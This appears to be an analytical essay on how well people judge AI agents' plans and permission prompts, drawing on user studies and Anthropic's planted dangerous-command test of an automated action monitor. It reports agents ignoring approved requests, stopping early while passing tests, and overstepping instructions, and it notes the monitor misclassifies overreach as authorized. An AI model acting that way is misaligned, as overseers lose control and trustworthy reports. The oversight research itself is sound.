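In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI-written papers with human ones and attributes 29% of the quality gap to execution and the rest to the ideas. The first Stanford panel, by contrast, preferred the AI ideas. The quality of a paper's idea and its execution correlate at only 0.10, which suggests that a good idea does not guarantee a good study, but does not show how well anyone could have predicted a paper's success from its proposal.

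### What a proposal reviewer should ask

Nobody has tested whether better questions would have raised the correlations in the execution study. But the faults that appeared only during execution suggest several questions that the first panel was not asked directly.

The first is how likely the method is to work, scored separately from how good the project would be if it did. Reviewers rated expected effectiveness on a ten-point scale, which let them imagine a success and score that. Suppose a reviewer would give a project 7 if the method works and 3 if it does not, and puts the chance of success at 30%. The expected score is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2, but a reviewer who assumes success would give the project 7.

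A proposal also needs to define "works" by naming the simplest alternative that the method has to outperform. One AI idea in the execution study used several stages of prompting to make a model more empathetic, but did no better than a basic prompt that asked for empathy. The prostate genes also did no better than random ones. If a proposal does not include a simple alternative, the reviewer can add one and ask why the elaborate method should do better.

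Reviewers can check some of the materials themselves in a few minutes, for example by confirming that each dataset exists and contains the information the experiment needs. If a dataset fails either check, the experiment will have to change, so the reviewer is approving a different experiment from the one people will run.

Reviewers can also ask what would be cut first if time or money ran short, and whether they would still approve the proposal without it. All six AI ideas that called for human evaluations were carried out without them. A reviewer who mainly likes the expensive part of a plan should ask who will pay for it, or score the plan as if that part were missing.

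Finally, a reviewer can ask for the smallest experiment that could show the idea is wrong, and make approval of the rest depend on its result. For a prompting method, this might be an afternoon spent comparing it with the basic prompt on fifty questions. In the execution study, each idea went from a half-hour review to about a hundred hours of work with no second decision in between.

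## Judging step-by-step plans for everyday tasks

Booking a flight or setting an alarm takes minutes, so researchers can ask many people to judge plans for such tasks and then see how each plan turns out. Because the judges need no special training, these studies are closer than research reviews to what most users of AI agents do. In the largest such study, people trusted flawed plans as often as good ones.

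### Trust in good and flawed plans

For *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju recruited 347 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed results from 248. Each person did six tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The assistant wrote a plan with numbered main steps and sub-steps, then turned each main step into one action in a simulated bank, airline or other service. The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the original plans were good and three were flawed.

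About half the participants could edit the plans, while the others had to use them unchanged. Within each half, some people then checked every action and could correct it, and the rest let the assistant run on its own. This gave four groups of 60 to 64 people.

For each plan, people said whether they trusted that carrying it out could give a correct outcome. The researchers compared the answers with their own ratings of the plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that a plan covered every requirement and gave all the necessary details. A person's calibrated trust in a plan is

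$$CT = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if they trusted a plan rated 5, or distrusted a plan rated below 5} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The average score was 0.50. Since half the original plans were flawed, people would get this score by trusting every plan, distrusting every plan or tossing a coin. The 127 people who could not edit the plans trusted 87% of the good ones and 87% of the flawed ones, so their catch rate was 13% and their sensitivity $d'$ was zero. In each group, between 79% and 97% of people trusted each flawed plan.

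Here are the results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plans nor correct the actions:

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Carried out correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| 2. Credit card repayment | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| 3. Television repair booking | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| 4. Weekday alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| 5. Return flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
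| 6. Trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

The success rate varied by 98 percentage points across the tasks, but the share of people who trusted the plan varied by only 15. The assistant carried out every plan whether or not people trusted it, so these results include the outcomes of distrusted plans, which approval records usually lack. If 100 people had judged each plan, they would have trusted a plan 520 times, and about 281 of those runs (54%) would have succeeded. They would have distrusted a plan 80 times, and about 40 of those runs (50%) would have succeeded. These estimates assume that each plan was equally likely to succeed for people who trusted it and people who didn't, which is reasonable because they all saw the same plan and could not affect the run. Approving only the trusted plans would therefore have raised the success rate from 53.5% to about 54%. The real group distrusted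 a plan only about 50 times, so the gap between 54% and 50% could easily be chance.

People's familiarity with language models and automatic assistants barely correlated with their calibrated trust in the plans, with coefficients of only about 0.05. The three flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so extra caution about payments and repairs would have made the participants look more discerning than they were. The averages show no sign of this effect.

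### Good plans that failed and a flawed plan that worked

The researchers asked people about the outcome but scored their answers against the quality of the plan. The trip to Japan, for example, had a good plan in which the user would choose between several itineraries. When the assistant ran on its own, it chose for the user and nearly always picked an itinerary that did not fit the request. The researchers counted the 81% who trusted this plan as well calibrated, although 94% of the runs failed.

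People who checked each action could have stopped the assistant from choosing the wrong itinerary, but even with these checks only about 23% of the runs succeeded. Before relying on a step such as "ask the user", an approver should find out whether the agent will stop and wait for an answer, and then be ready to read what it offers.

In Task 2, by contrast, a plan the researchers considered flawed usually led to a result scored as correct. The user wanted to pay off a credit card and gave only the last five digits of its number, but the plan had no step for looking up the full number. In their appendix, the researchers describe this as an error that prevents correct execution, yet they count 78% of the automatic runs as correct and do not explain the discrepancy. The missing step may not have mattered in the simulation, or the scoring may have been lenient. Either way, most people who trusted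 this plan were counted as poorly calibrated even though the result was then scored as correct.

Across the whole study, 235 of the 717 runs that started from a plan rated 5 (33%) gave a wrong result, so an overseer who approved only those plans would not have prevented these failures. In about half of them, the assistant chose the right action but got a detail wrong, and in most of the others it failed to produce a valid action at all. Current agents make fewer such mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, but a complete plan still does not guarantee a correct answer. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 13 people repaired plans for questions such as the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. The finished plans contained nearly all the essential steps, scoring 2.8 to 2.9 out of 3, but only 64% to 71% of the final answers were correct.

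In the six-task study, the researchers' ratings of plan quality had a correlation of 0.40 with correct execution, while users' trust had a correlation of only 0.06 with those ratings. The plans therefore contained useful evidence about the outcome, but users mostly missed it. The 0.40 figure is a rough guide because it is based on six original plans and the raters knew exactly how the assistant turned steps into actions.

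### What editing did to the plans

Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. Their changes lowered the average quality of all three good plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The alarm plan declined most. The assistant set the alarms correctly in 89% to 95% of runs without editing, but in only 75% to 82% with editing. People used the delete-step button 394 times, more than the add and split buttons combined, so they may have removed details that the assistant needed.

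Editing did help with the two currency exchanges. The plan placed both exchanges in one main step. The assistant turned each main step into one action, so it bought the euros but never sold the dollars. Users had to split the step in two to fix this. Few did, but average plan quality rose from 2.0 to about 2.35, and the share of correct runs rose from zero to between 10% and 13%.

On average, editing gained about 12 percentage points on the exchanges and lost about 13 on the alarms. If those two tasks were typical, letting users rewrite plans would help overall only when flawed plans were at least as common as good ones. Across all six tasks, the group that could both edit plans and correct actions had the highest success rate, 56%, but the fully automatic group reached 54%, and the difference could be due to chance. Involvement also made the work more demanding and left people less confident.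 One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", although a couple had clearly needed another look.

### Choosing between two plans

People who cannot tell whether one plan is good enough might still be able to tell which of two is better. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu et al., 2025) tested this with Planorama, a website where 126 people answered 300 maths and trivia questions. For each question, language models had written two plans for a person to carry out with a calculator or a web search. Most participants first chose the plan they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately. They then followed one of the two plans, picked at random. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 executions.

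To decide which plan was more helpful, Balepur and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates the difficulty of a task from the skill of the people who attempt it. The probability that person $j$ gets item $i$ right is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_i(\theta_j - \beta_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the person's skill, $\beta_i$ the difficulty of answering that question with that plan, and $\gamma_i$ a measure of how sharply the item separates strong from weak solvers. A similar formula covers the time taken for correct answers. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower difficulty counts as the more helpful.

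Most users preferred the more helpful plan in 52.0% of the maths pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs. With 150 pairs of each kind, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither figure is clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Balepur and colleagues also had an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o carry out the same plans, which is closer to what happens when someone approves an agent's plan. Users preferred the plan that worked better for the agent 55.3% of the time in maths and 49.0% in trivia.

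Noise explains part of this poor result. Only eight or nine people carried out each plan on average, so luck must often have decided which of two similar plans looked more helpful, and even a perfect judge would have scored well below 100%. Balepur and colleagues argue that the plans really did differ because the better plan in each pair led to clearly better results, but this is weak evidence, since they had sorted the plans by those same results, which would produce a gap even between identical plans. The agent's results are better evidence. In 62.7% of the trivia pairs, the plan that helped people more also helped the agent more, which is about three standard errors above chance. At least for trivia, some plans really were more helpful than others, and trying them out with an agent predicted which ones better than asking people to choose.

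A majority vote could also hide good individual judgment if different plans help different people and each person knows which suits them best. Random assignment allowed a test of this by comparing people who received the plan they had chosen with people who received the other one. The two groups were about equally accurate and fast, with few exceptions. This is the stronger of the two results because it averages over many plans, so luck with any single plan matters much less. It also gives developers who train models on people's choices between answers a reason for caution.

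However, the choice in Planorama was unusually hard. Balepur and colleagues had checked the plans by hand, so users were mostly choosing between two sound plans rather than spotting a bad one. Users also had little reason to choose carefully, because their choice did not affect which plan they received.

### What users looked at and what they missed

Users' preferences partly followed surface features of the plans. Users favoured plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. In trivia they also liked plans that repeated words from the question, and in maths they liked plans with less varied wording, perhaps because repeated phrases such as "calculate x, calculate y" look orderly. Together with a measure of readability, these features explained 12% of the variation in preferences in maths and 14% in trivia. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness in maths and about 5% in trivia,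 where shorter plans were more helpful.

Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. In one maths pair, everyone chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer. The other plan was correct but ended with a needless instruction to round the result. In another pair, users preferred the familiar method of adding up a basketball player's points before dividing by the number of games. Only 30% of those who followed that plan got the right answer, while everyone who followed the less familiar plan of working out the points per game did. With so few people per plan, some of these gaps will be due to chance, but users could have found the mistake in the neatly structured plan by working through it.

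Other faults appeared only when someone carried out the plan. One question was where the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team, came from. Users preferred a plan that used a single search, but when one person tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page about a tournament. The other plan split the search in two, and everyone who used it succeeded. Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts at the least helpful plans and found that most failed because people or the agent carried out correct steps badly.

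The flawed plans in the six-task study all read sensibly but did not fit the assistant's tools. The currency plan put two transactions in one step, where the assistant could make only one. The repair plan ended with a step to notify the user, but the assistant had no action for this, and in the researchers' example it submitted the repair request again. Users had to know how the assistant worked to catch these faults. The tutorial explained the rule of one action per step, and people who edited plans could open a list of the available actions, but someone who only asked whether the plan made sense would have found little wrong. This may be why people did so much better in the gripper experiment, where the plans contained everything needed to check them.

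Users can also miss an assumption that the plan never mentions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company supervised a web-browsing agent whose plans they could edit. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. In a follow-up study, people judged finished work, and those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

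An approver can look for these faults by asking, for each step, which tool will carry it out, what information that tool needs and where the information will come from. This would have exposed the missing card number and the repair step with no matching action, and raised the question of who would choose the itinerary. None of these studies tested such a checklist, so its effect on how many faults approvers catch is unknown.

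### What planning and clarifying questions added

A planning step may be useful even if people judge plans poorly, because it gives them a chance to explain what they want. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a Microsoft agent for Excel. One asked questions, proposed a plan of up to seven steps and waited for the user to start it, while the other began editing the workbook at once. Each of 24 spreadsheet users tried both versions on similar tasks, such as making a personal budget and a personal schedule, or choosing a holiday and a film from a dataset.

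The workbooks were much the same with and without planning. Budgets had a median of 9 different features with planning and 10.5 without, and people choosing a holiday or film used about the same number of data columns either way. Twenty-two people were very satisfied with the workbook they made with planning, and 23 with the one they made without it. Yet most preferred the planning version on nearly every question about creativity and collaboration. The main exceptions were people analysing a dataset, who were closer to neutral. Planning took longer (10.4 minutes against 8.8) but reduced the average number of follow-up requests for changes from 2.2 to 1.4.

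These results do not rule out a modest improvement in quality. The researchers counted what the workbooks contained but did not check whether the formulas were right, and almost everyone was already satisfied without planning. Participants may also have preferred planning partly because the tutorial demonstrated more features of the planning version.

Only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan they saw, and only two edited it directly, although 14 spoke well of being able to edit it. Their sense of control over the agent therefore came partly from edits they could have made but did not, so an approver's satisfaction with a planning step is poor evidence that the step is catching mistakes.

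Most of the useful exchange happened before the plan appeared. The agent asked 99 clarifying questions, and people answered 88 of them. These answers supplied 37% of people's new requirements in the planning version. Without planning, people expressed a similar share (35%) only after seeing the agent's first edits. People added almost the same number of requirements in the two versions (6.5 and 6.4 per person), so the questions mostly led them to state their requirements earlier. The timing matters little for a budget, which the user can correct later, but it could matter a great deal for a payment or a non-refundable ticket.

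The benefit of clarifying questions depends on whether the agent asks about the right things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for different kinds of users, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Even good questions can make people less careful afterwards. Participants in *Is That Clear?* (2026) who had answered clarifying questions spent less time reviewing the response and were more willing to use it unchanged. When the response went against what they wanted, they were more likely to leave the error in if the agent had asked about that point. Approvers should therefore check that the plan follows their answers.

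### From paid participants to real users

Participants in the six-task study earned about £8 an hour, plus five pence for each high-quality plan or correct result. The money and flights in their tasks were imaginary. In Planorama, participants received course credit or a dollar per question, and the 12 most accurate and fastest solvers won an extra $50, a bonus for solving questions rather than for choosing good plans. The spreadsheet study came closest to real use, since people built budgets and schedules for themselves and could keep them.

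People probably check more carefully when a mistake would harm them. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students who tried a general-purpose agent trusted it least, and most wanted to approve its actions, when it handled an email they could not take back. They were much more relaxed about a recommendation they could ignore. Real users also know their own plans and preferences, so they should notice a wrong date or an unwanted hotel more easily than a stranger working from a script. But wanting to approve an action doesn't mean judging it well, and nobody in these studies faced the consequences of a bad payment.

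Other differences from real use make the experimental results look too favourable. The six-task study excluded people who failed attention checks and four who had produced many poor plans, whereas some real users are inattentive. Real users also approve plans day after day. In the study by He, Kim and colleagues, sessions lasted less than three hours, yet people who at first checked intermediate results carefully later accepted plausible ones without verifying them. Real users may also fail to learn from their mistakes if they never discover them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collected users' own accounts of failures in planning and execution, warns that serious failures may go unnoticed.

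The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to current agents. The researchers chose three flawed plans out of six, whereas a current agent would probably write fewer bad plans and carry out good ones more reliably. That would raise the success rate among approved plans without making users any better at telling good plans from bad ones. A plan that reads sensibly but fails because of a detail about the agent's tools would be just as hard for an ordinary user to catch, and users who rarely see a plan fail have less reason to look for flaws.

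## Approving software plans and following them into execution

Programmers who approve an agent's plan have advantages over the people who judged flight bookings and trivia questions. They know the field, can open the code the plan refers to, and can test the result. Coding agents also keep detailed logs, so researchers can see what happened after a programmer approved a plan.

### From the request to the accept button

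Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, have plan modes much like Claude Code's. Cursor's agent asks clarifying questions, searches the project for relevant code and writes a plan. The user can edit the plan as text or ask for changes in chat before clicking a button to have the agent build it. Cursor's *Plan Mode* recommends planning for work that touches many files or has several reasonable solutions, and going straight to the code for quick changes. Cursor advises users to undo a wrong result, make the plan more specific and run it again.

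*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose plans always have the same seven sections: the goal, the context, the files to modify, the files to create, the steps, the criteria for checking the result, and the risks. The user either approves the plan or sends it back. The agent can also plan again during execution, for instance when a failing test reveals a deeper problem. Unless the agent shows the user this new plan, it is following a plan the user hasn't approved.

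In Claude Code, approving a plan also sets how closely the user supervises the work that follows. According to Anthropic, the key combination that normally switches modes also approves the plan if the user presses it at the approval prompt, so some recorded approvals may be accidental. If the user has started a terminal session with the option to bypass all permission checks, nothing blocks edits before the user approves the plan.

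### How many approved plans became merged code

Atlassian, which makes the task-tracking software Jira, built a coding system called HULA and recorded what happened to its plans. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes two months of use by the company's own engineers. An engineer picked a task, and a planner based on OpenAI's GPT-4 listed the files to change and described each change. The engineer could edit the plan or ask for a new one. Once the engineer approved the plan, a second agent wrote the code. An engineer who was satisfied with the code opened a pull request, which asks colleagues to review a change and merge it into the main code.

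| Stage | Tasks | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer asked for a plan | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Colleagues merged the change | 56 | 59% |

Of the 433 approved plans, 56 (13%) led to merged code. For most of the others (281), HULA produced code but the engineer did not open a pull request. Engineers were therefore much more selective about code than about plans.

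One likely reason is that approving a plan committed them to almost nothing. It was the only way to see the code, and they could still walk away afterwards, so they may often have approved a plan just to see the code it would produce. In a survey of 109 engineers who had used HULA, only 41% agreed that the planned changes matched the task description, and 36% that the changes matched what they would have done themselves. These figures suggest that engineers approved some plans they had doubts about. They don't directly contradict the 82% approval rate, because the survey covered HULA's plans in general and engineers could repair a plan before approving it.

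The plans also left out many relevant files, which is hard to notice by reading them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues ran HULA without human help on 369 tasks that Atlassian's engineers had already completed. On average, the planner found only 30% of the files that the engineers had changed, and its list matched theirs exactly for 15% of the tasks. Yet 71% of the surveyed engineers agreed that the files HULA identified were relevant, which is possible because a list can contain only relevant files and still omit most of the ones that matter. A reader can check a listed file by opening it, but has to know or search the code to notice a missing one.

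Nobody built the 94 plans that engineers did not approve in HULA, so its records, like most approval records, don't show whether those plans would have succeeded. If we count only merged code as success, we can still calculate the highest possible catch rate, the share of bad plans that engineers stopped. Even if all 94 would have failed, engineers stopped 94 of 471 bad plans, or 20%, and approved the other 377. If some of the 94 would have succeeded, the catch rate was lower.

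But a plan can be useful even if it never leads to merged code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted anyone who did not take the next step in HULA as having dropped out, but engineers could copy HULA's code to their own branch and finish it by hand. In the survey, 61% agreed that the code was easy to understand and modify, while only 33% agreed that it solved their task. Some of the 281 abandoned attempts probably saved their engineers time.

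Colleagues also reject pull requests for reasons unrelated to quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests that coding agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. Of these, 36% were clear failures, for example because tests failed. Another 31% were rejected because they duplicated other work, a newer change had replaced them, or nobody had kept them active. The remaining 33% had no recorded reason. If HULA's 39 unmerged pull requests had the same mix, about 14 were clear failures.

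Merging can overstate an agent's success too. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers had to give feedback or make corrections themselves in 15% of 364 merged pull requests. The 13% for HULA is therefore a rough lower limit on the share of approved plans that were useful, and the true share could be several times higher. The figure is also for GPT-4 in 2024. Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* later reported about 900 merged pull requests, but not how many approved plans they came from.

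### Thirty-two approved plans with the same test result

In the Waypoint study, Felder and colleagues had agents carry out every accepted plan, which avoided HULA's problem of unfinished work. Each of the 16 developers planned two features, one in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and one in Waypoint, a tool that divides a plan into parts the reviewer can respond to one by one. In a Waypoint plan, the agent marks which assumptions it has confirmed in the code, lists the alternatives it rejected and ends each phase with checks that it or a person must complete. Waypoint hides technical detail until the reviewer opens it.

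In the ten interviews that led to this design, six people described shallow review. Reviewers often checked whether the agent had understood the request rather than whether its proposal would work. One person spent less than five minutes on plans but then read the code line by line. Another barely looked at the finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown". Relying on the plan in this way is safe only if the agent does what the plan describes.

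With Waypoint, developers spent an average of 18 minutes reviewing and revising a plan, including the time the agent took to revise it, compared with 8 minutes in ordinary plan mode. They made 83 separate comments and requests, compared with 54, and more of these concerned substance. They asked for tests or evidence 20 times, compared with 6, and corrected or added to what the software should do 15 times, compared with 7. Even so, in 7 of the 32 sessions, the developer accepted the plan without making any comment or request that the researchers could count.

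Agents followed 31 of the 33 checkable requests in Waypoint plans but only 11 of the 18 in ordinary ones. If the requests were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, but they came from only 13 people, some of whom made several. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in ordinary plans concerned promised tests, final checks or delivery in small steps. The seventh concerned the software itself, as did both requests ignored in Waypoint plans, one of which was for a button to restore deleted bookmarks. Waypoint also tells the agent to attach evidence to each check as it works, and this instruction may explain the better adherence just as well as the longer review does.

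The study neither supports nor undermines the idea that approval predicts success, because every result passed the researchers' tests, with or without a plan. A stricter measure would have shown differences between the runs. The tests covered the server but not what users see on the screen. In one run from an ordinary plan, the agent stopped after the server work, left out the planned web and mobile changes and still passed every test. That run and three others failed type checking, an automatic check that the parts of a program fit together. Two runs, possibly among these four, broke tests that had passed before. Felder and colleagues do not compare these faults with the developers' confidence in each plan, which would have given a first, small measure of how well that confidence predicted the outcome.

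If an agent passes the tests with or without a plan, reviewing the plan can't raise the pass rate, but it can still change what the agent builds. One developer asked for the trash folder to delete bookmarks after 30 days and to show how many days remained. The agent built both features, though no test required them.

Developers were somewhat more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan on its own (3.88 versus 3.38 on a five-point scale), and 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. Their scores on a comprehension quiz did not differ significantly between the two tools. The quiz had only three questions, two about an unfamiliar codebase rather than the plan, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. Still, developers were more willing to approve plans without any measured gain in understanding, much as the spreadsheet users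 preferred planning although their workbooks came out about the same.

### When a plan makes the work worse

People who approve plans usually assume that an agent works better with a plan than without one. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave their coding agent eight versions of its four-phase workflow. All four models tested fixed fewer bugs without the workflow, although GPT-5 mini and the coding model Devstral-small lost little because they already tended to follow similar steps on their own. The models often fixed even fewer bugs when the workflow was missing a single phase than when they had no workflow.

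The models' actions suggest why. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no workflow than with one that omitted the reproduction phase. The omission therefore acted almost like a prohibition, making the models less likely to take a useful step they would otherwise have taken unprompted. This result and HULA's missing files are good reasons for approvers to check what a plan leaves out.

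The size of the effect is less certain. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, but in 349 of its runs without the reproduction phase, it wrote commands in a form the agent software could not read, a technical failure that is little evidence about planning. DeepSeek-V3 lost little without the validation phase, which it tended to skip anyway. The result also concerns a general workflow for fixing bugs, so it does not show how often a flawed plan for a particular feature would be worse than no plan.

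Adding a sensible step to a plan could also make the outcome worse. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when its workflow began with running the project's existing tests, apparently because the long test output led the model to start setting up the test environment. A reviewer who adds a precaution to every plan therefore won't always make the result safer.

Repeating the workflow every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describe similar remedies of their own. They split plans into small units and keep the plan in view throughout, because agents are "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". Some also have two models write rival plans and use the disagreements to find weak assumptions.

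Even when an agent follows a good plan, the outcome depends a good deal on chance. Liu and colleagues ran the standard workflow three times on 497 bugs. Depending on the model, 19% to 42% of the bugs were fixed in some runs but not in others. The instructions were the same each time, so nobody could have predicted those differences by reading the instructions.

### Approving a plan or approving each command

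Users can judge each action as it comes up instead of judging a whole plan. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent shows a permission prompt before it runs most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of these prompts.

Anthropic attributes the low figure to approval fatigue. According to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By June 2026, 62% of users had either told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands or used a mode that skips approval prompts. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time, so a long run of approvals may show habit rather than growing trust.

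Approval prompts also give the user little to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and side-by-side views of edits as the most informative things that agents ask people to approve, and a raw command on a single line as among the least. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine even though the script could do anything. The paper found that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt had given them too little information.

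A command does have one advantage over a plan, since it is what the computer will run. A plan describes the purpose of the work, but the agent may not follow it.

It is tempting to conclude from the 39% and the 3% that people judge plans more carefully. They may do so, but a rejection rate cannot show it. With the symbols used earlier, where $b$ is the base rate and $h$ and $f$ are the shares of good and bad proposals that the overseer approves,

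$$\text{rejection rate} = b(1-h) + (1-b)(1-f).$$

If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would reject 0.1% of commands. Users who reject 3%, or 30 in a thousand, might be stopping the dangerous command and 29 safe ones, or stopping 30 safe ones and approving the dangerous one. Anthropic put the approval rate for prompts at 93% when it introduced auto mode and at 97% in August 2026. The rise could mean that users had become less careful or that the agent was proposing fewer bad commands.

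Rejecting a plan also differs from rejecting a command. In Claude Code, the user chooses "No, keep planning" and then explains what to change. If users reject 39% of the versions they see, they see an average of 1.6 versions (1/0.61) per approved plan, and may never abandon a task. HULA's 18% is the share of tasks whose plans engineers never approved, even after revising them, so it can't be compared with the 39%.

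Planted faults give a more direct measure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting harmless faults, blocking them before they take effect, and also tracking how fast reviewers approve and how often they edit. Anthropic ran a large test with planted faults, but only for commands.

### The dangerous command in the middle of the session

Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the research company recorded each tester's answer. Anthropic then had the model that reviews actions in auto mode check the same commands.

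The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The programmer Simon Willison points out that the check would still have let 11% of the commands through. Adding the testers would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just 6 of the 116 that the check missed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16.

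Because every planted command was dangerous, this design measures a real catch rate, which rejection rates and approval logs cannot. But it does not measure how often testers or the check would have stopped safe commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. If we treat the 3% of prompts that users reject in practice as people's false alarms, the sensitivity $d'$ is about 0.8 for people and 3.9 for the check. These figures are rough because they combine different people, commands and versions of the check, but the gap is too large for a difference in strictness alone to explain. The figures also suggest that people can tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent.

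Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but it compares different people, because each tester met only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when that command appeared. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that met the command late may have included a larger share of careless testers.

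The testers were also working on someone else's code, in an environment where nothing of theirs could break. Developers would probably be more careful with their own database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more attentive, and the commands were clearly dangerous. So the 13.6% could be too low or too high for real work.

The choice of commands probably favoured the automated check, because it could recognize obviously destructive commands without knowing what the user wanted. Anthropic found that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses it examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorize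 overwriting the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also notes that automated permission systems missed some overreach when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. Users know what they meant, so an attentive user should do better on such cases than on the average command in the experiment.

In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users choose their own mode. If people keep manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if both modes checked actions equally well. Anthropic published all these figures in an announcement of its own product's new default. It still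 advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Which decisions deserve an approver's time

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a short talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman (2023) proposed a much more demanding kind of approval. He expected companies to give AI systems more and more authority because the systems would work faster and be easier to manage than people. He suggested that the systems should ask for a person's approval before any consequential action, such as making a large payment or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its pros and cons, not just press "okay", so the system might need to teach them the background and even quiz them.

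Schulman called the idea "deeply flawed" because people would want to drop a requirement that slows everything down, and because regulators could come under pressure to use it to protect jobs that AI should be allowed to do. The Waypoint quiz suggests a third problem, which is that a person can understand a plan perfectly and still approve a bad one, because the quiz tests whether they understood the plan rather than whether the plan is good. A system that writes both the lesson and the quiz could also omit the same crucial fact from both. Nobody seems to have measured whether this kind of approval catches more bad decisions.

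Informed approval is too slow for most actions, so someone has to choose where to use it. Let $p$ be the chance that a proposal is bad, $c$ the catch rate, $L$ the loss that nobody could undo later and $t$ the cost of the reviewer's time. Leaving aside good proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects, review is worth its cost when

$$p\,c\,L > t, \quad\text{or}\quad L > \frac{t}{p\,c}.$$

Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, and answering a prompt takes ten seconds. Suppose also that reviewing a plan takes ten minutes, one plan in five is bad, and the reviewer catches a fifth of the bad ones. The catch rates for commands come from Anthropic's experiment.

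| What the person reviews | Catch rate | Loss at which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| A command, average tester | 13.6% | about $1,200 |
| A command after 50 or more prompts | 5% | about $3,300 |
| A command that the automated check has allowed | 5% | about $29,000 |
| A plan | 20% | $250 |

The dollar figures change in simple proportion to my assumptions. If one plan in fifty is bad, for example, reviewing a plan pays only above $2,500.

 

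Based on these numbers, having a person quickly review ordinary commands is a poor use of time, especially if an automated check has already screened them. Reviewing the plan is worthwhile whenever a bad plan would waste half a day's work.

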